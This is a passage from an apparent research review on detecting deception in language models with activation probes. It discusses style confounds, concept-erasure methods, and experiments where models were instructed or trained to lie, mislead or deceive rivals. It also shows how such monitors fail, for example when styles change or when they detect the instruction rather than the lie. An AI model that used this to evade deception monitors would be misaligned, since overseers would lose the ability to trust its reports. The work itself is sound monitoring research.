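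One could ask the model several times, in separate conversations, whether the article exists. A consistent "no" would suggest a lie, by the logic Ren and colleagues use to establish belief. Some definitions of deception make this check unnecessary. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) initially counted both fabricated information and a failure to acknowledge uncertainty as deception, and made no assumptions about what the model believes. Under that definition, the invented citation is deceptive whether or not the model believes the article exists. But a probe trained on such labels may detect unwarranted confidence, which is useful to know about but isn't the same as lying.

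### A terse lie under a word limit

If a prompt allows only one word, a model asked how many moons Mars has can say "Two" or lie and say "One". The limit makes both answers short and doesn't affect whether the model lies, so length can't distinguish the lie from the truth. Length would become an elicitation artefact if only the lying prompts included the limit. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this by asking for one short sentence in both the honest and lying conditions.

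A length limit can also show whether length is a mediator. If lying normally shortens answers and a probe relies on this, the probe should do worse when honest answers are equally short. But short answers also have less room for hedges, details and questions back, so a drop in performance might not be due to length alone.

A short answer can itself be part of the deception. If a user asks whether a drug is safe and limits the answer to ten words, a model could reply "Yes, most patients tolerate it well" and omit that the drug is dangerous during pregnancy. The model may have had no room for the warning, or it may have used the limit as an excuse to leave it out. Removing the limit would help to distinguish the two, since a candid model should then add the warning.

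### A true answer that misleads

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) uses an American court case, *Bronston v. United States*, to illustrate deception without lying. An examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

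Bronston's answer was direct, specific and free of hedges. He deceived by answering a different question, so a probe could ignore style without losing anything that could help detect the deception. Wording matters more in an example from Berger's prompts about how manta rays move. The false answer is that they fly, and the misleading one is that the manta ray "appears to fly". Adding "appears to" makes the claim true, but it could still mislead, so the hedge is part of the deception.

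Berger ran two experiments on three small open models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In one, the models answered 97 questions by choosing between an honest answer, a false one, and one that was true but misleading. The prompt told them either to lie or to deceive without lying, and included either no examples or two. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the kind of answer the prompt asked for. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

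| Model | Lie, no examples | Lie, two examples | Mislead, no examples | Mislead, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 74% | 64% | 52% | 76% |
| Llama | 67% | 67% | 35% | 69% |
| Mistral | 31% | 59% | 16% | 23% |

Gemma could mislead without lying whether or not the prompt included examples, but Llama could do so only with examples. Mistral failed with both prompts, and without examples it chose the honest answer 63 times out of 97. The models only had to pick a misleading answer that Berger had written, which is easier than composing one. Berger also acknowledges that the models may have been following cues or playing a role, without any strategy to influence beliefs.

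The other experiment tested truth probes, which are classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. Berger trained them on about 60 per cent of 6,217 statements, using the outputs of the ten attention heads (components within a model's layers) most informative about truth. One version used each statement alone, and the other used it as the reply to a question. Berger then tested both versions on the three kinds of answer from the first experiment. The table shows how often each probe classified an answer as false, which would count as detecting deception.

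| Model and probe | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, statement alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, in dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Llama, statement alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, in dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral, statement alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, in dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

With statements alone, all three probes detected significantly more lies than misleading truths. In dialogue, they detected 16 to 26 percentage points more of the misleading truths than before, and the gap between lies and misleading truths remained significant only for Gemma. Mistral's dialogue probe flagged more misleading truths than lies, but this is weak evidence because the probe had classified only 61 per cent of ordinary test statements correctly.

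Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have detected something about deceptiveness as well as falsity. They may also have reacted to replies that did not answer the question. In one example, the question is about what hippos eat, and the misleading reply is about what African predators hunt. Harmless replies that don't answer the question would be a useful control. Berger also fed in the answers without the instruction to deceive, so the probes had no deceptive intention to detect. The experiment therefore shows how truth probes respond to misleading text, but not how they would respond to a model that was trying to mislead.

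### How to tell the relations apart

To help tell these cases apart, researchers can change what makes the model lie and see whether the marker persists, or change the style and see whether the lie persists.

| Relation | If the elicitation changes, the marker ... | If the style changes, the deception ... |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation artefact | disappears or changes with the prompt | persists |
| Uncertainty as common cause | appears wherever there is doubt, even in honest answers | persists, if there was any |
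| Mediator | persists | persists |
| Constitutive marker | persists while the model deceives by the same means | ends or turns into a plain lie |

Researchers could change the elicitation by replacing an instruction to lie with an incentive, or by giving honest and lying models the same instructions about style. In RogueAI, for instance, Candussio and colleagues could remove "divert" from the guilty agent's prompt, or add it to the innocent agent's, and see whether the guilty agent still asks more questions back than the innocent one.

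Von Klinski and colleagues made such a change with a test that sets truth against obedience. The model is told to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, so the true answer "(13)" breaks the formatting rule and the false answer "[11]" follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the false answer as more truthful. The exception scored 0.96, but it ranked answers in the wrong order on other tests. Disobedience apparently went along with dishonesty in most of the probes' training data, and making the probes ignore length or hedging would not have removed that link.

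Uncertainty may be causing a marker that survives a change of prompt, so the marker isn't necessarily a mediator. Researchers can reduce this risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, as Pacchiardi and colleagues did. Lying on instruction and lying for gain may also affect a model's wording differently, so a marker that disappears when the prompt changes isn't necessarily an artefact. It could be a mediator for one kind of lying and absent from the other.

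Experiments that change the style are easier to interpret. When Asad and colleagues told the Qwen model to sound more confident, it kept deceiving, so it was not using low commitment to deceive. *Position* (2026) describes the reverse check, which uses honest texts that keep surface features typical of deception. Probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often falsely flagged such texts as deceptive, including harmless sarcasm and recitation.

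However, a new style can introduce new differences. In *Rift* (2026), models invented their own lies in a bluffing game, and an internal measure called residual rank was higher for every lie than for its truthful counterpart. It rose further when the prompt told the models to hide their deception. The paper does not attribute the whole increase to concealment, because that prompt was also longer and residual rank can rise with length.

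Few markers measured so far fit a single row of the table. Expressed confidence comes closest to a clear result. Low confidence can disappear while the deception continues, but we don't know whether lying causes low confidence. In Werewolf, the wolves kept using extra expressions of certainty even when told to talk like villagers. This is consistent with a mediator, but the extra certainty could also come from knowing who the other wolves are.

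The questions in RogueAI could be both an artefact of the prompt and part of the deception, because diverting a question is a way to avoid admitting guilt. The vague phrases in *Beyond Belief* may belong to the genre that the prompt requested, or they may serve to make an invented scandal hard to check. Hedging could fit any of the four relations, and the RogueAI data cannot show which, because nobody recorded what the agents were unsure of. The role of length is also unclear, because nobody has checked whether the guilty agent's shorter answers left out something that the detective needed to know.

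## Ways to make a probe ignore style, and what each removes

Suppose a researcher wants a probe to ignore hedging because the hedges in the training lies came from the prompt. They could change the training examples, correct the probe's scores or remove information from the activations. These methods can produce quite different probes, partly because "ignoring" hedging has more than one meaning.

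### What it means to ignore style

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, relate three conditions that a classifier might meet. For a deception probe and hedging, they are:

- The score is independent of style overall, so hedged answers and unhedged answers have the same distribution of scores.
- The score is independent of style given the label, so hedged lies score like unhedged lies, and hedged honest answers like unhedged honest answers.
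- The score doesn't change when style alone is altered, so adding hedges to an answer or deleting them leaves its score as it was. Veitch and colleagues call this counterfactual invariance.

If lies contain more hedges than honest answers, even a perfect lie detector fails the first condition, because its average score is higher on hedged answers. In RogueAI, a detector that gave every answer by the deceptive agent a 1 and every answer by the truthful agent a 0 would average about 0.64 on hedged answers and 0.46 on unhedged ones, without using hedges as evidence. It could equalise the averages only by scoring some answers incorrectly. It meets the other two conditions.

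Under their assumptions, Veitch and colleagues show that a score with counterfactual invariance must also meet one of the other two conditions, and that the source of the labels determines which. If the label causes the text, as when a model decides to lie and then writes, the score must be independent of style given the label. If the text causes the label and a common cause links the label to style, the score must be independent of style overall. Lie detection can involve the second case too, because some researchers have a judge read each answer and decide whether it is deceptive, as Asad and colleagues did with GPT-5 Nano. (*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) later derived the same conditions from weaker assumptions.)

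The wrong penalty can make a classifier more sensitive to style. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT, an older language model, with a penalty for any difference in scores between two styles. One version compared the styles across all examples, and the other compared them within each label. In one test, the classifier had to tell from a product review whether the product was tagged as clothing, and the "style" was whether the review was positive. The within-label penalty was the right one because the product category affects the text. When the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives, predictions were more stable with the within-label penalty than with no penalty, and less stable with the overall penalty.

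A probe can also meet the second condition without meeting the third. If extra hedges raised the scores of some lies and lowered the scores of others, these effects could cancel out across the dataset. A probe can meet the third condition without the second if doubt both causes the hedging and affects the activations directly. A probe that detects doubt would then give hedged honest answers higher scores on average, even if deleting the hedges didn't change any score. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties discard too much information when there is such a common cause.

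### What it costs to ignore style

We can compare these conditions by extending the earlier calculation with a lie signal x and hedging y. We now assume each feature averages 1.5 standard deviations higher in lies than in honest answers, instead of 1, still with independent noise of variance 1. The table gives the AUROC for three scores, again calculated as Φ(separation/√2).

| Score | Lies differ in style as in training | No difference in style | Difference reversed |
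|---|---|---|---|
| x + y (uses style) | 0.933 | 0.773 | 0.500 |
| x (ignores style given the label) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| x − 0.36y (uncorrelated with style overall) | 0.738 | 0.841 | 0.913 |

The last row follows from the first of the three conditions. With equal numbers of lies and honest answers, x and y have an overall covariance of 0.5625, only because both are higher in lies. The overall variance of y is 1.5625, so subtracting 0.5625/1.5625 = 0.36 times y from x cancels the correlation. The resulting probe treats hedging as a sign of honesty, so I would not say it ignores style. It does worst where hedging still indicates a lie and best where the relation has reversed.

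The choice between the first two rows depends on how often the relation holds. If it is merely absent in the other settings, using style raises the average AUROC across settings only when the relation holds in more than about 51 per cent of them. If it reverses in the other settings, it has to hold in more than 82 per cent. These thresholds don't depend much on the strength of the style feature. If style separates the classes by 1.0 instead of 1.5, and the probe weights each feature by its strength, they are 51 and 79 per cent.

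But an average may be the wrong thing to optimise. Someone mainly worried about a model that has learned to hide its hedges would care more about the fall to 0.500 than about the gain from 0.856 to 0.933.

### Changing the examples

The simplest way to break the link between style and lying is to choose examples in which the two are unrelated. A researcher can sort answers into bins by length and keep equal numbers of lies and honest answers from each bin. For a yes-or-no marker, such as whether an answer is hedged, the researcher can include equal numbers of hedged lies, unhedged lies, hedged honest answers and unhedged honest answers.

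In the earlier example of the moons of Mars, lying shifted the activations by αu and style shifted them by βv. In balanced data, lies average αu + βv/2 and honest answers average βv/2, so the difference of means is αu, with no style component. A researcher with too few examples to discard any can give the rare combinations more weight instead, but this doesn't help if a combination never occurs.

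Matching controls only for the markers that researchers choose to match. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test or from an ordinary user. The test prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the user prompts 113, so Devbunova sorted them into 30 length bins and drew equal numbers of both kinds from each bin. The probe, trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, still relied on layout. When another model rewrote user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. It recognised none of the test prompts written as conversation.

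A second probe, trained on all four combinations of source and layout, misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten user prompts and none of the conversational test prompts. This is a large improvement, but Devbunova drew the test examples from the same four collections as the training examples, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections.

*Excess Separability*, a 2026 paper on detecting whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training, sets a stricter standard by requiring researchers to compare a probe with the strongest classifier they can build from surface differences between the two sets of examples. Researchers could make the same comparison for a deception probe after matching, to check for markers they missed.

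Pairing is a tighter form of matching. *CG-Probes* (2026), which trains probes to grade patients' questions, pairs each question with a higher-grade variant on the same topic, so the difference of means doesn't reflect the topic. But an artificial match can introduce a new difference. *Rift* lengthened honest prompts with neutral filler, from an average of 42.8 tokens to 72.9, to match the length of the prompts that asked for lies. It padded only the honest prompts, so a probe trained on this data could learn to detect filler.

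### Rewriting answers and adding styles

A researcher can create hedged honest answers, instead of looking for them, by having a language model rewrite existing answers. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) prompts a model to write a verbose and a concise version of a text with exactly the same meaning. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) uses one prompt to change vocabulary and another to change syntax. The researcher can add the paired versions to the training set, and can also test the third condition directly by measuring how much the probe's score changes between versions.

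It is hard to change the style of an answer without changing its content. Lengthening "Mars has one moon" requires adding details, perhaps the moon's name or the year of its discovery, and these are new claims. Hedging is even harder to change separately, because "Probably just one, I think" gives the same number as "Mars has one moon" but commits the speaker to less.

Rewriting models also make changes that nobody asked for. *RATE* (2024) measures how features of a text affect the scores given by reward models, which rate answers during training. To account for the unrequested changes, it rewrites each text twice. The first rewrite might remove the hedges and the second put them back. It then compares the two rewrites with each other, because both contain unrequested changes.

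Such side effects can also hide a problem. Some of Devbunova's multiple-choice rewrites accidentally included answers, and the first probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of these rewrites as tests. After she removed the answers, it classified 94 to 95 per cent of them as tests.

Rewritten answers are also off-policy, so if a researcher rewrites only the lies, the probe can again succeed by detecting who wrote the text. Rewriting the honest answers too prevents this, but the probed model is then reading a version of its lie that it didn't write, which may not produce the same activations as telling the lie.

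One way to make a probe ignore style is to have the probed model answer in many styles, as Kumar did when he trained Gemma 3 probes on added styles such as pirate talk. If each style is equally common among lies and honest answers, style cancels out of the difference of means. However, the probe may not ignore styles outside the training set.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) applied the same idea to smaller changes. It trained a probe on text with random typos, changed punctuation and misplaced capitals, each in about half of the examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe detected 97.5 per cent of its targets in clean text and 93.8 per cent in text with five changes combined. The test changes were much like the training ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how the probe would handle new kinds of change. A typo also alters text far less than a new tone of voice does.

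### Correcting the score

A researcher can also leave the probe unchanged and correct its scores. This means counting the hedges in each answer, fitting a regression that predicts the probe's score from the count, and subtracting the prediction from the actual score. Kumar removed entropy from his probes' scores in much the same way.

The regression slope can include part of the effect of lying as well as the effect of hedging. In the two-feature example, the score x + y rises by 1 for each unit of y among answers with the same label. A regression over all the answers gives a slope of 1.36, because answers with more hedging are also more likely to be lies. Subtracting 1.36y leaves x − 0.36y, the probe in the bottom row of the table. If the regression includes the label, or uses only honest answers, the slope is 1 and the correction leaves x. The researcher needs labels only to estimate the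 slope, so the correction also works on unlabeled answers.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a similar problem with images. They studied embeddings, the vectors that a vision model computes, for chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (the counterpart of a lie) without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube (the counterpart of style). The two were strongly associated, with a collapsed lung in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without one.

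One existing method regresses the image embeddings on whether a tube is present and subtracts the result. This made tubes easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The AUROC of a small neural network for detecting tubes rose by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the vision model. The regression had attributed part of the collapsed lung's effect to the tube, so the subtraction moved the embeddings of images with tubes too far.

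### Projecting out a style direction

Another option is to change the probe's weights. Let d be the deception direction and s a unit vector along which style changes the activations. The projected direction is

d′ = d − (d·s)s.

Since d′·s = 0, moving an activation along s no longer changes the score. If style affects the activations only along s, the probe meets the third condition.

Projection can be useful even after balancing. Balanced data gives the direction αu, but if u and v are not perpendicular, a change of style still moves the score by αβ(u·v). Projecting out v prevents this but also removes some signal. If the cosine between u and v is 0.6 and the noise is equal in all directions, the separation between lies and honest answers falls by 20%. A separation of 1.5 would fall to 1.2, which lowers the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.802.

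The obvious way to estimate s is to subtract the average activation of unhedged answers from that of hedged ones. This fails if every lie in the training data is hedged and no honest answer is, because the hedged answers are then the lies. Then s points in the same direction as d, so d′ is zero, and removing style also removes the difference between lies and honest answers.

A weaker association damages the probe more subtly. Suppose that 80 per cent of lies and 20 per cent of honest answers are hedged, that there are as many lies as honest answers, and that α = β = 1 with u and v perpendicular. Lies then differ from honest answers by u + 0.6v on average, and hedged answers differ from unhedged ones by v + 0.6u. Projecting the hedging difference out of the lying difference leaves a multiple of u − 0.6v, so the new probe gives an answer a lower lie score if it is hedged.

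He et al. give a general formula for this contamination. The overall covariance between the activations and style is the average covariance within each label plus a second term. That term is proportional to the difference in activations between the labels times the difference in how common the style is under each label, and it does not reflect how the model represents style.

Estimating s from honest answers only is a partial remedy. The difference between hedged and unhedged honest answers is βv, which contains no u because none of the answers is a lie. If the training data has no hedged honest answers, the researcher can generate some, for example by telling the model to answer truthfully but tentatively.

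The remedy is partial for several reasons:

- Honest hedges often report doubt, so s may include the model's uncertainty as well as its tone. Removing s would then also remove information about whether the model knew the answer.
- A model may represent a hedge in a lie differently from a hedge in an honest answer, in which case some of the style in lies remains.
- With few examples, s is noisy. In the X-ray data, only about 100 of the images used to estimate the direction showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and each embedding had 768 dimensions. Tubes remained easier to detect in that group than He and colleagues' method should have allowed.

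Some probes give the unwanted feature its own dimension. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests one such probe, Truth2D, which projects activations into a two-dimensional space designed to separate truth from polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated).

### Linear concept erasure

Projection changes one probe, whereas linear concept erasure changes the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the style in them. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced an early erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). To erase hedging, for example, a researcher trains a linear classifier to detect it, projects the activations onto the directions that the classifier does not use, and repeats with a new classifier. Joshi and colleagues used a similar procedure to erase exclamation marks.

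INLP can remove more than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference between the group means, and found that the single projection was enough to defeat linear classifiers. Most of INLP's additional effects came in later rounds, and random projections had similar effects.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that changes the activations as little as possible, as measured by the mean squared change. Its name stands for "least-squares concept erasure". It works in three steps:

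1. Rescale the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations (whitening).
2. Project out the directions that covary with style.
3. Undo the rescaling.

*MidSteer* (2026) shows that the simple projection is the special case in which the activations already have zero mean, equal variance and no correlations.

LEACE guarantees that, after erasure, no linear classifier can predict style from the activations with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when hedged and unhedged answers have the same mean activation, or equivalently when every activation has zero covariance with style.

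The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only on the data used to fit the eraser. A study by He and colleagues tested the eraser on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones. On the fitting data, a linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for the erased attribute. On new photographs, linear classifiers reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The remaining nonlinear traces matter less for a linear deception probe, which can't use them, than for a more complex detector.

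A more serious problem is that the guarantee covers style overall, but not within lies or within honest answers. Any linear probe trained on the erased activations gives hedged and unhedged answers the same average score. If hedging is more common in one group than the other, a useful probe can do this only by scoring hedged and unhedged answers differently among lies, among honest answers or both. He et al. prove that when style and label are associated, no erasure can remove all linear information about style, both overall and within each label, while keeping any linear signal of the label.

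They also calculate which comparisons erasure makes harder. Let β now be the share of lies among hedged answers minus the share among unhedged ones, and let the probe separate lies from honest answers of the same style by Δ standard deviations. If probe scores are normally distributed, erasure lowers the AUROC for hedged lies against unhedged honest answers from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2). With Δ = 1.5 and β = 0.6, the AUROC falls from 0.856 to 0.664. For unhedged lies against hedged honest answers, it rises from 0.856 to 0.955, but such pairs are rare when lies tend to be hedged.

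*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a method that erases an unwanted concept while exactly preserving the covariance between the activations and the label. This is possible only if style and the label have different directions, so SPLICE can't help with data in which they coincide.

SPLICE also has no advantage over LEACE if the probe is retrained after erasure without a penalty on large weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, any two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions, and SPLICE and LEACE remove the same directions. The choice between them matters for probes that keep their old weights or use a penalty, as most logistic-regression probes do.

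He and colleagues instead developed TC-LEACE, a version of the eraser that removes the style direction within each label and leaves alone any difference that comes from the label itself. For a deception probe, this would mean estimating one style direction from honest answers and another from lies, then removing both. The table shows the AUROC on the chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung and for detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

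| Linear classifier for ... | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (higher is better) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Tube, given the diagnosis (lower is better) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE therefore removed much more of the signal but hid the tube only negligibly better. The reason for the loss is algebraic and applies to any vectors, though language models may behave differently, since the comparison used image embeddings and only one pair of attributes.

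The choice of eraser made little difference on the face photographs, where most attributes were only weakly associated. In the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs, β averaged 0.23, and LEACE lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 on comparisons between images that differed in the erased attribute. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that loss. For hedging in RogueAI, β is about 0.19, so erasing it overall might lower a probe's AUROC by a few hundredths. In a training set where one prompt produces all the hedges and all the lies, β is close to 1, and erasing hedging overall would leave a linear probe almost nothing to detect.

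## Instructed lies: what detection survives a change of style or length

A researcher can test whether a probe depends on style by changing the style of lies and honest answers in the same way. If a model answers every question like a pirate, pirate talk doesn't distinguish its lies from its honest answers, and a probe that responds only to lying should work as well as before. Kumar ran this test on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

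### Eight styles on Gemma 3

Kumar's 1,000 questions came in roughly equal parts from two collections of factual questions and from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each model answered every question under both an honest and a lying prompt, and the probes read only the last token. Kumar trained a probe at every layer and kept the best one, excluding the first 30 per cent of layers because they might mostly encode the system prompt. On new answers of the same kind, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

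In the style test, the system prompt began with "Answer honestly" or "Deliberately give a false answer" and then prescribed a style: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic or sarcastic. For example, a model asked for the capital of France in pirate style should name Paris if told to be honest, and might name Marseille if told to lie. Each model produced 200 honest and 200 lying answers per style, and Kumar scored them with the old probes without retraining those probes.

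| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer the probe reads | 8 of 26 | 33 of 34 | 23 of 48 | 27 of 62 |
| AUROC without an imposed style | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Mean AUROC over eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Highest | 0.820 (formal) | 0.865 (Shakespearean) | 0.672 (pirate) | 0.544 (pirate) |
| Lowest | 0.499 (pirate) | 0.542 (robotic) | 0.566 (sarcastic) | 0.429 (robotic) |

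With 400 answers per style, an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 is consistent with guessing. On the 27B model, every style falls within that range except robotic, which falls below it. Adding one sentence to the system prompt made a nearly perfect probe no better than guessing.

According to Kumar, the probe learns slight stylistic differences between lies and honest answers when no style is imposed, and its performance collapses when an instruction to talk like a pirate overwrites them. In this account, larger models follow such instructions more faithfully, so their probes' performance drops more, while the 1B model often fails to adopt the style and some of the differences remain.

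The toy model of the moons of Mars helps to show what must have happened inside the models. If pirate talk added the same vector to the activations of every answer, all the scores would shift by the same amount, and the AUROC among pirate answers would not change. For the AUROC to drop to 0.5, the style instruction must have removed the difference the probe relied on, or moved it to a direction the probe doesn't measure. Removal fits Kumar's explanation. But a model could also represent an instruction to lie differently when another instruction follows it, and then the probe could fail without having learned anything about style.

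### Training on other styles, and the choice of layer

Kumar then retrained the 4B and 27B probes on the original data plus answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic). On the four styles left out of training, the mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the probes were fragile only because their training data was too narrow.

For the 27B model, two changes could explain the rise from 0.485 to 0.983, which looks like an almost complete recovery. Kumar retrained the probe with the added styles, and he also selected the best layer again, which moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. He reports how a probe without the added styles does at layer 34, so readers can separate the two effects.

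| Style | Layer 27, original data | Layer 34, original data | Layer 34, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate (added) | 0.544 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Formal (added) | 0.482 | 0.876 | 1.000 |
| Robotic (added) | 0.429 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Poetic (added) | 0.487 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Shakespearean (unseen) | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike (unseen) | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang (unseen) | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
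| Sarcastic (unseen) | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean of the unseen styles | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Without any added styles, the probe at layer 34 scores 0.921 on the unseen styles. Adding styles raises the score by another 0.06, which is only about an eighth of the total gain but removes more than three quarters of the remaining ranking errors. Nearly all of this improvement is in the Shakespearean and sarcastic styles, because the probe already made almost no errors on the other two.

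Kumar lists the change of layer among the limitations but attributes the whole collapse to the training data. The table doesn't support this, because the probes in the first two columns had the same kind of training data. The 4B results contain a similar jump that he doesn't explain. On the four unseen styles, the 4B probe without added styles averaged 0.778 in the first experiment and 0.916 in the second. On the childlike style alone, its score rose from 0.675 to 0.998.

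The trend with model size is also doubtful. On the original data, every layer beyond the first 30 per cent had an AUROC above 0.996, so Kumar chose among layers that differed by a few thousandths. For the 27B model, the confidence interval for the best layer ran from layer 9 to layer 61. Choosing a layer this way gives almost no indication of how well the probe will work on a new style. The 4B probe, which was the most robust, used the second-to-last layer, while the others used layers between 31 and 48 per cent of the way through. The difference between the models could therefore be due to layer depth rather than model size.

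Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a more extreme case of two probes that look equally good until the situation changes. In a simple game, the system prompt gives Llama 3.1 8B a secret bit (0 or 1) and instructs it to deceive rivals who ask for it. Jayabahu trained one probe on a standard version of the prompt and another on a variant, both to read the bit from the activations and both using only trials in which an ally asked. Under the variant, both probes read the bit correctly on every new trial with an ally. When a rival asked instead, the probe trained on the standard prompt had an AUROC of 0.986, and the probe trained on the variant had an AUROC of 0.080.

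A researcher who wants a probe that still works when the style changes should therefore use styled answers to choose its layer, then test it on styles that weren't used to make that choice. Reporting results for all layers would be even better, because it would show whether layer 27 or layer 34 of the 27B model is the exception.

Kumar also argues that no single direction carries the signal, but his evidence does not rule out the single deception direction that the projection methods assume. He reduced the activations to their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, and trained a probe on that alone. Its AUROC was between 0.609 and 0.804, whereas five components gave at least 0.908. But the original probe also projects the activations onto a single direction, and it scores at least 0.998. The result shows only that lying is not the largest source of variation in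 the activations, which could instead be the topic or style of the answer.

### Detecting the lie or the order to lie

All the styled answers, including those in the unseen styles, follow the same two opening instructions. The retrained probe's training data therefore includes the exact sentence "Deliberately give a false answer", followed by four different styles. The probe could do well on a fifth style by detecting the trace of that sentence in the activations.

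The models often gave the correct answer when instructed to lie. When the 4B model was told to give a false answer about which mammal builds a lodge, it described the beaver's elaborate lodges. It failed especially often on multiple-choice questions, where only 34 per cent of its "lies" omitted the correct answer. The probes gave these failed lies the same high scores as real ones.

Labelling failed lies as lies lowers the AUROC of even a perfect lie detector. If a share p of the answers labelled as lies really are lies, the detector ranks all of those above the honest answers. It can't distinguish the failed lies from honest answers, so it gets those comparisons right only half the time. Its AUROC is therefore p + (1 − p)/2.

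| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lies among answers labelled as lies | 71% | 59% | 66% | 62% |
| AUROC of a perfect lie detector | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| AUROC of Kumar's probe | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The probes score higher than a perfect lie detector could, so they must be detecting something other than whether the answer is a lie. The shares of real lies are approximate, because Kumar counted an answer as a lie whenever it did not contain the exact reference answer. "World War II" counted as a lie because the reference was "WWII". An answer that names the truth only to deny it would count as honest. Still, a perfect lie detector would reach 0.998 only if nearly all the answers counted as failed lies were real lies, and the beaver example shows that some are not.

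The same problem affects the retrained probes. If the models' failure rate at lying was about the same when they spoke in a style, then 0.983 is also too high for a lie detector. Kumar accepts that the identical scores favour the explanation that the probe recognises the prompt. He suggests that such a probe could still monitor intent by flagging a model under deceptive instructions, even when its answer happens to be correct. But anyone who controls the system prompt can read it. Monitoring intent is useful when the intent comes from somewhere else, and these experiments contain no such cases.

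Results on lies from a different source support the prompt explanation. Kumar tested probes trained on the factual questions, without added styles, on role-play conversations in which a scenario required the model to deceive in character. The probes' AUROC was between 0.443 and 0.572, while probes trained on the role-play conversations reached at least 0.982. For the two larger models, retraining the original probes at the layer that suited the role-play data did not help on average. A probe that detected lying in general should have transferred better. But Kumar could not verify that the role-play answers were false, and by some definitions characters in a role-play do not lie, so the poor transfer has more than one possible cause.

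Other datasets share this design. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the system prompt predicts the label perfectly in the training data of several earlier lie detectors.

Jayabahu's game suggests a remedy, which is to include training trials where the truth and the model's answer differ. When an ally asks, the secret bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it gave rivals a false answer on every test trial. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, because it followed the answer rather than the truth. Another probe, trained on both kinds of trial, scored 1.000, but it had about twice as many examples, so the mixture may not account for all of the improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe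 may simply be detecting a stored copy of it.

Kumar's data already contains examples that could play the same role. Under the lying prompt, 384 of the 27B model's 1,000 answers still included the correct answer. A new probe trained with these labelled as honest couldn't tell lies from honest answers by recognising the prompt alone. The failed lies are concentrated among the multiple-choice questions, so the training data would also need to balance the question formats. Otherwise, the probe could learn to treat multiple choice as a sign of honesty.

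### What the wording gives away

If the probes detect the prompt, they may not depend on the wording of the answers. The text-only baseline gives some support for this. Kumar reports how far each probe exceeds the baseline, and subtracting that margin from the probe's AUROC gives a baseline AUROC of about 0.56 for the 1B model, 0.55 for 4B, 0.49 for 12B and 0.48 for 27B. Word choice, as far as a simple word count can measure it, therefore can't account for a score of 0.998.

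This makes it harder to believe that the probes failed because pirate talk had replaced stylistic cues. Kumar says the probes appear to use hedging, shorter answers and a change of register, but he did not measure any of these. The lies printed in the paper contain no hedging. In one, Gemma 3 answers a question about a Diana Ross album with "Absolutely!" and the wrong song, then enthuses about her voice. In another, it says Bob Dylan's highway was "Route 66, absolutely". These are only a few examples, but they suggest that Gemma 3 may sound eager and certain when told to lie.

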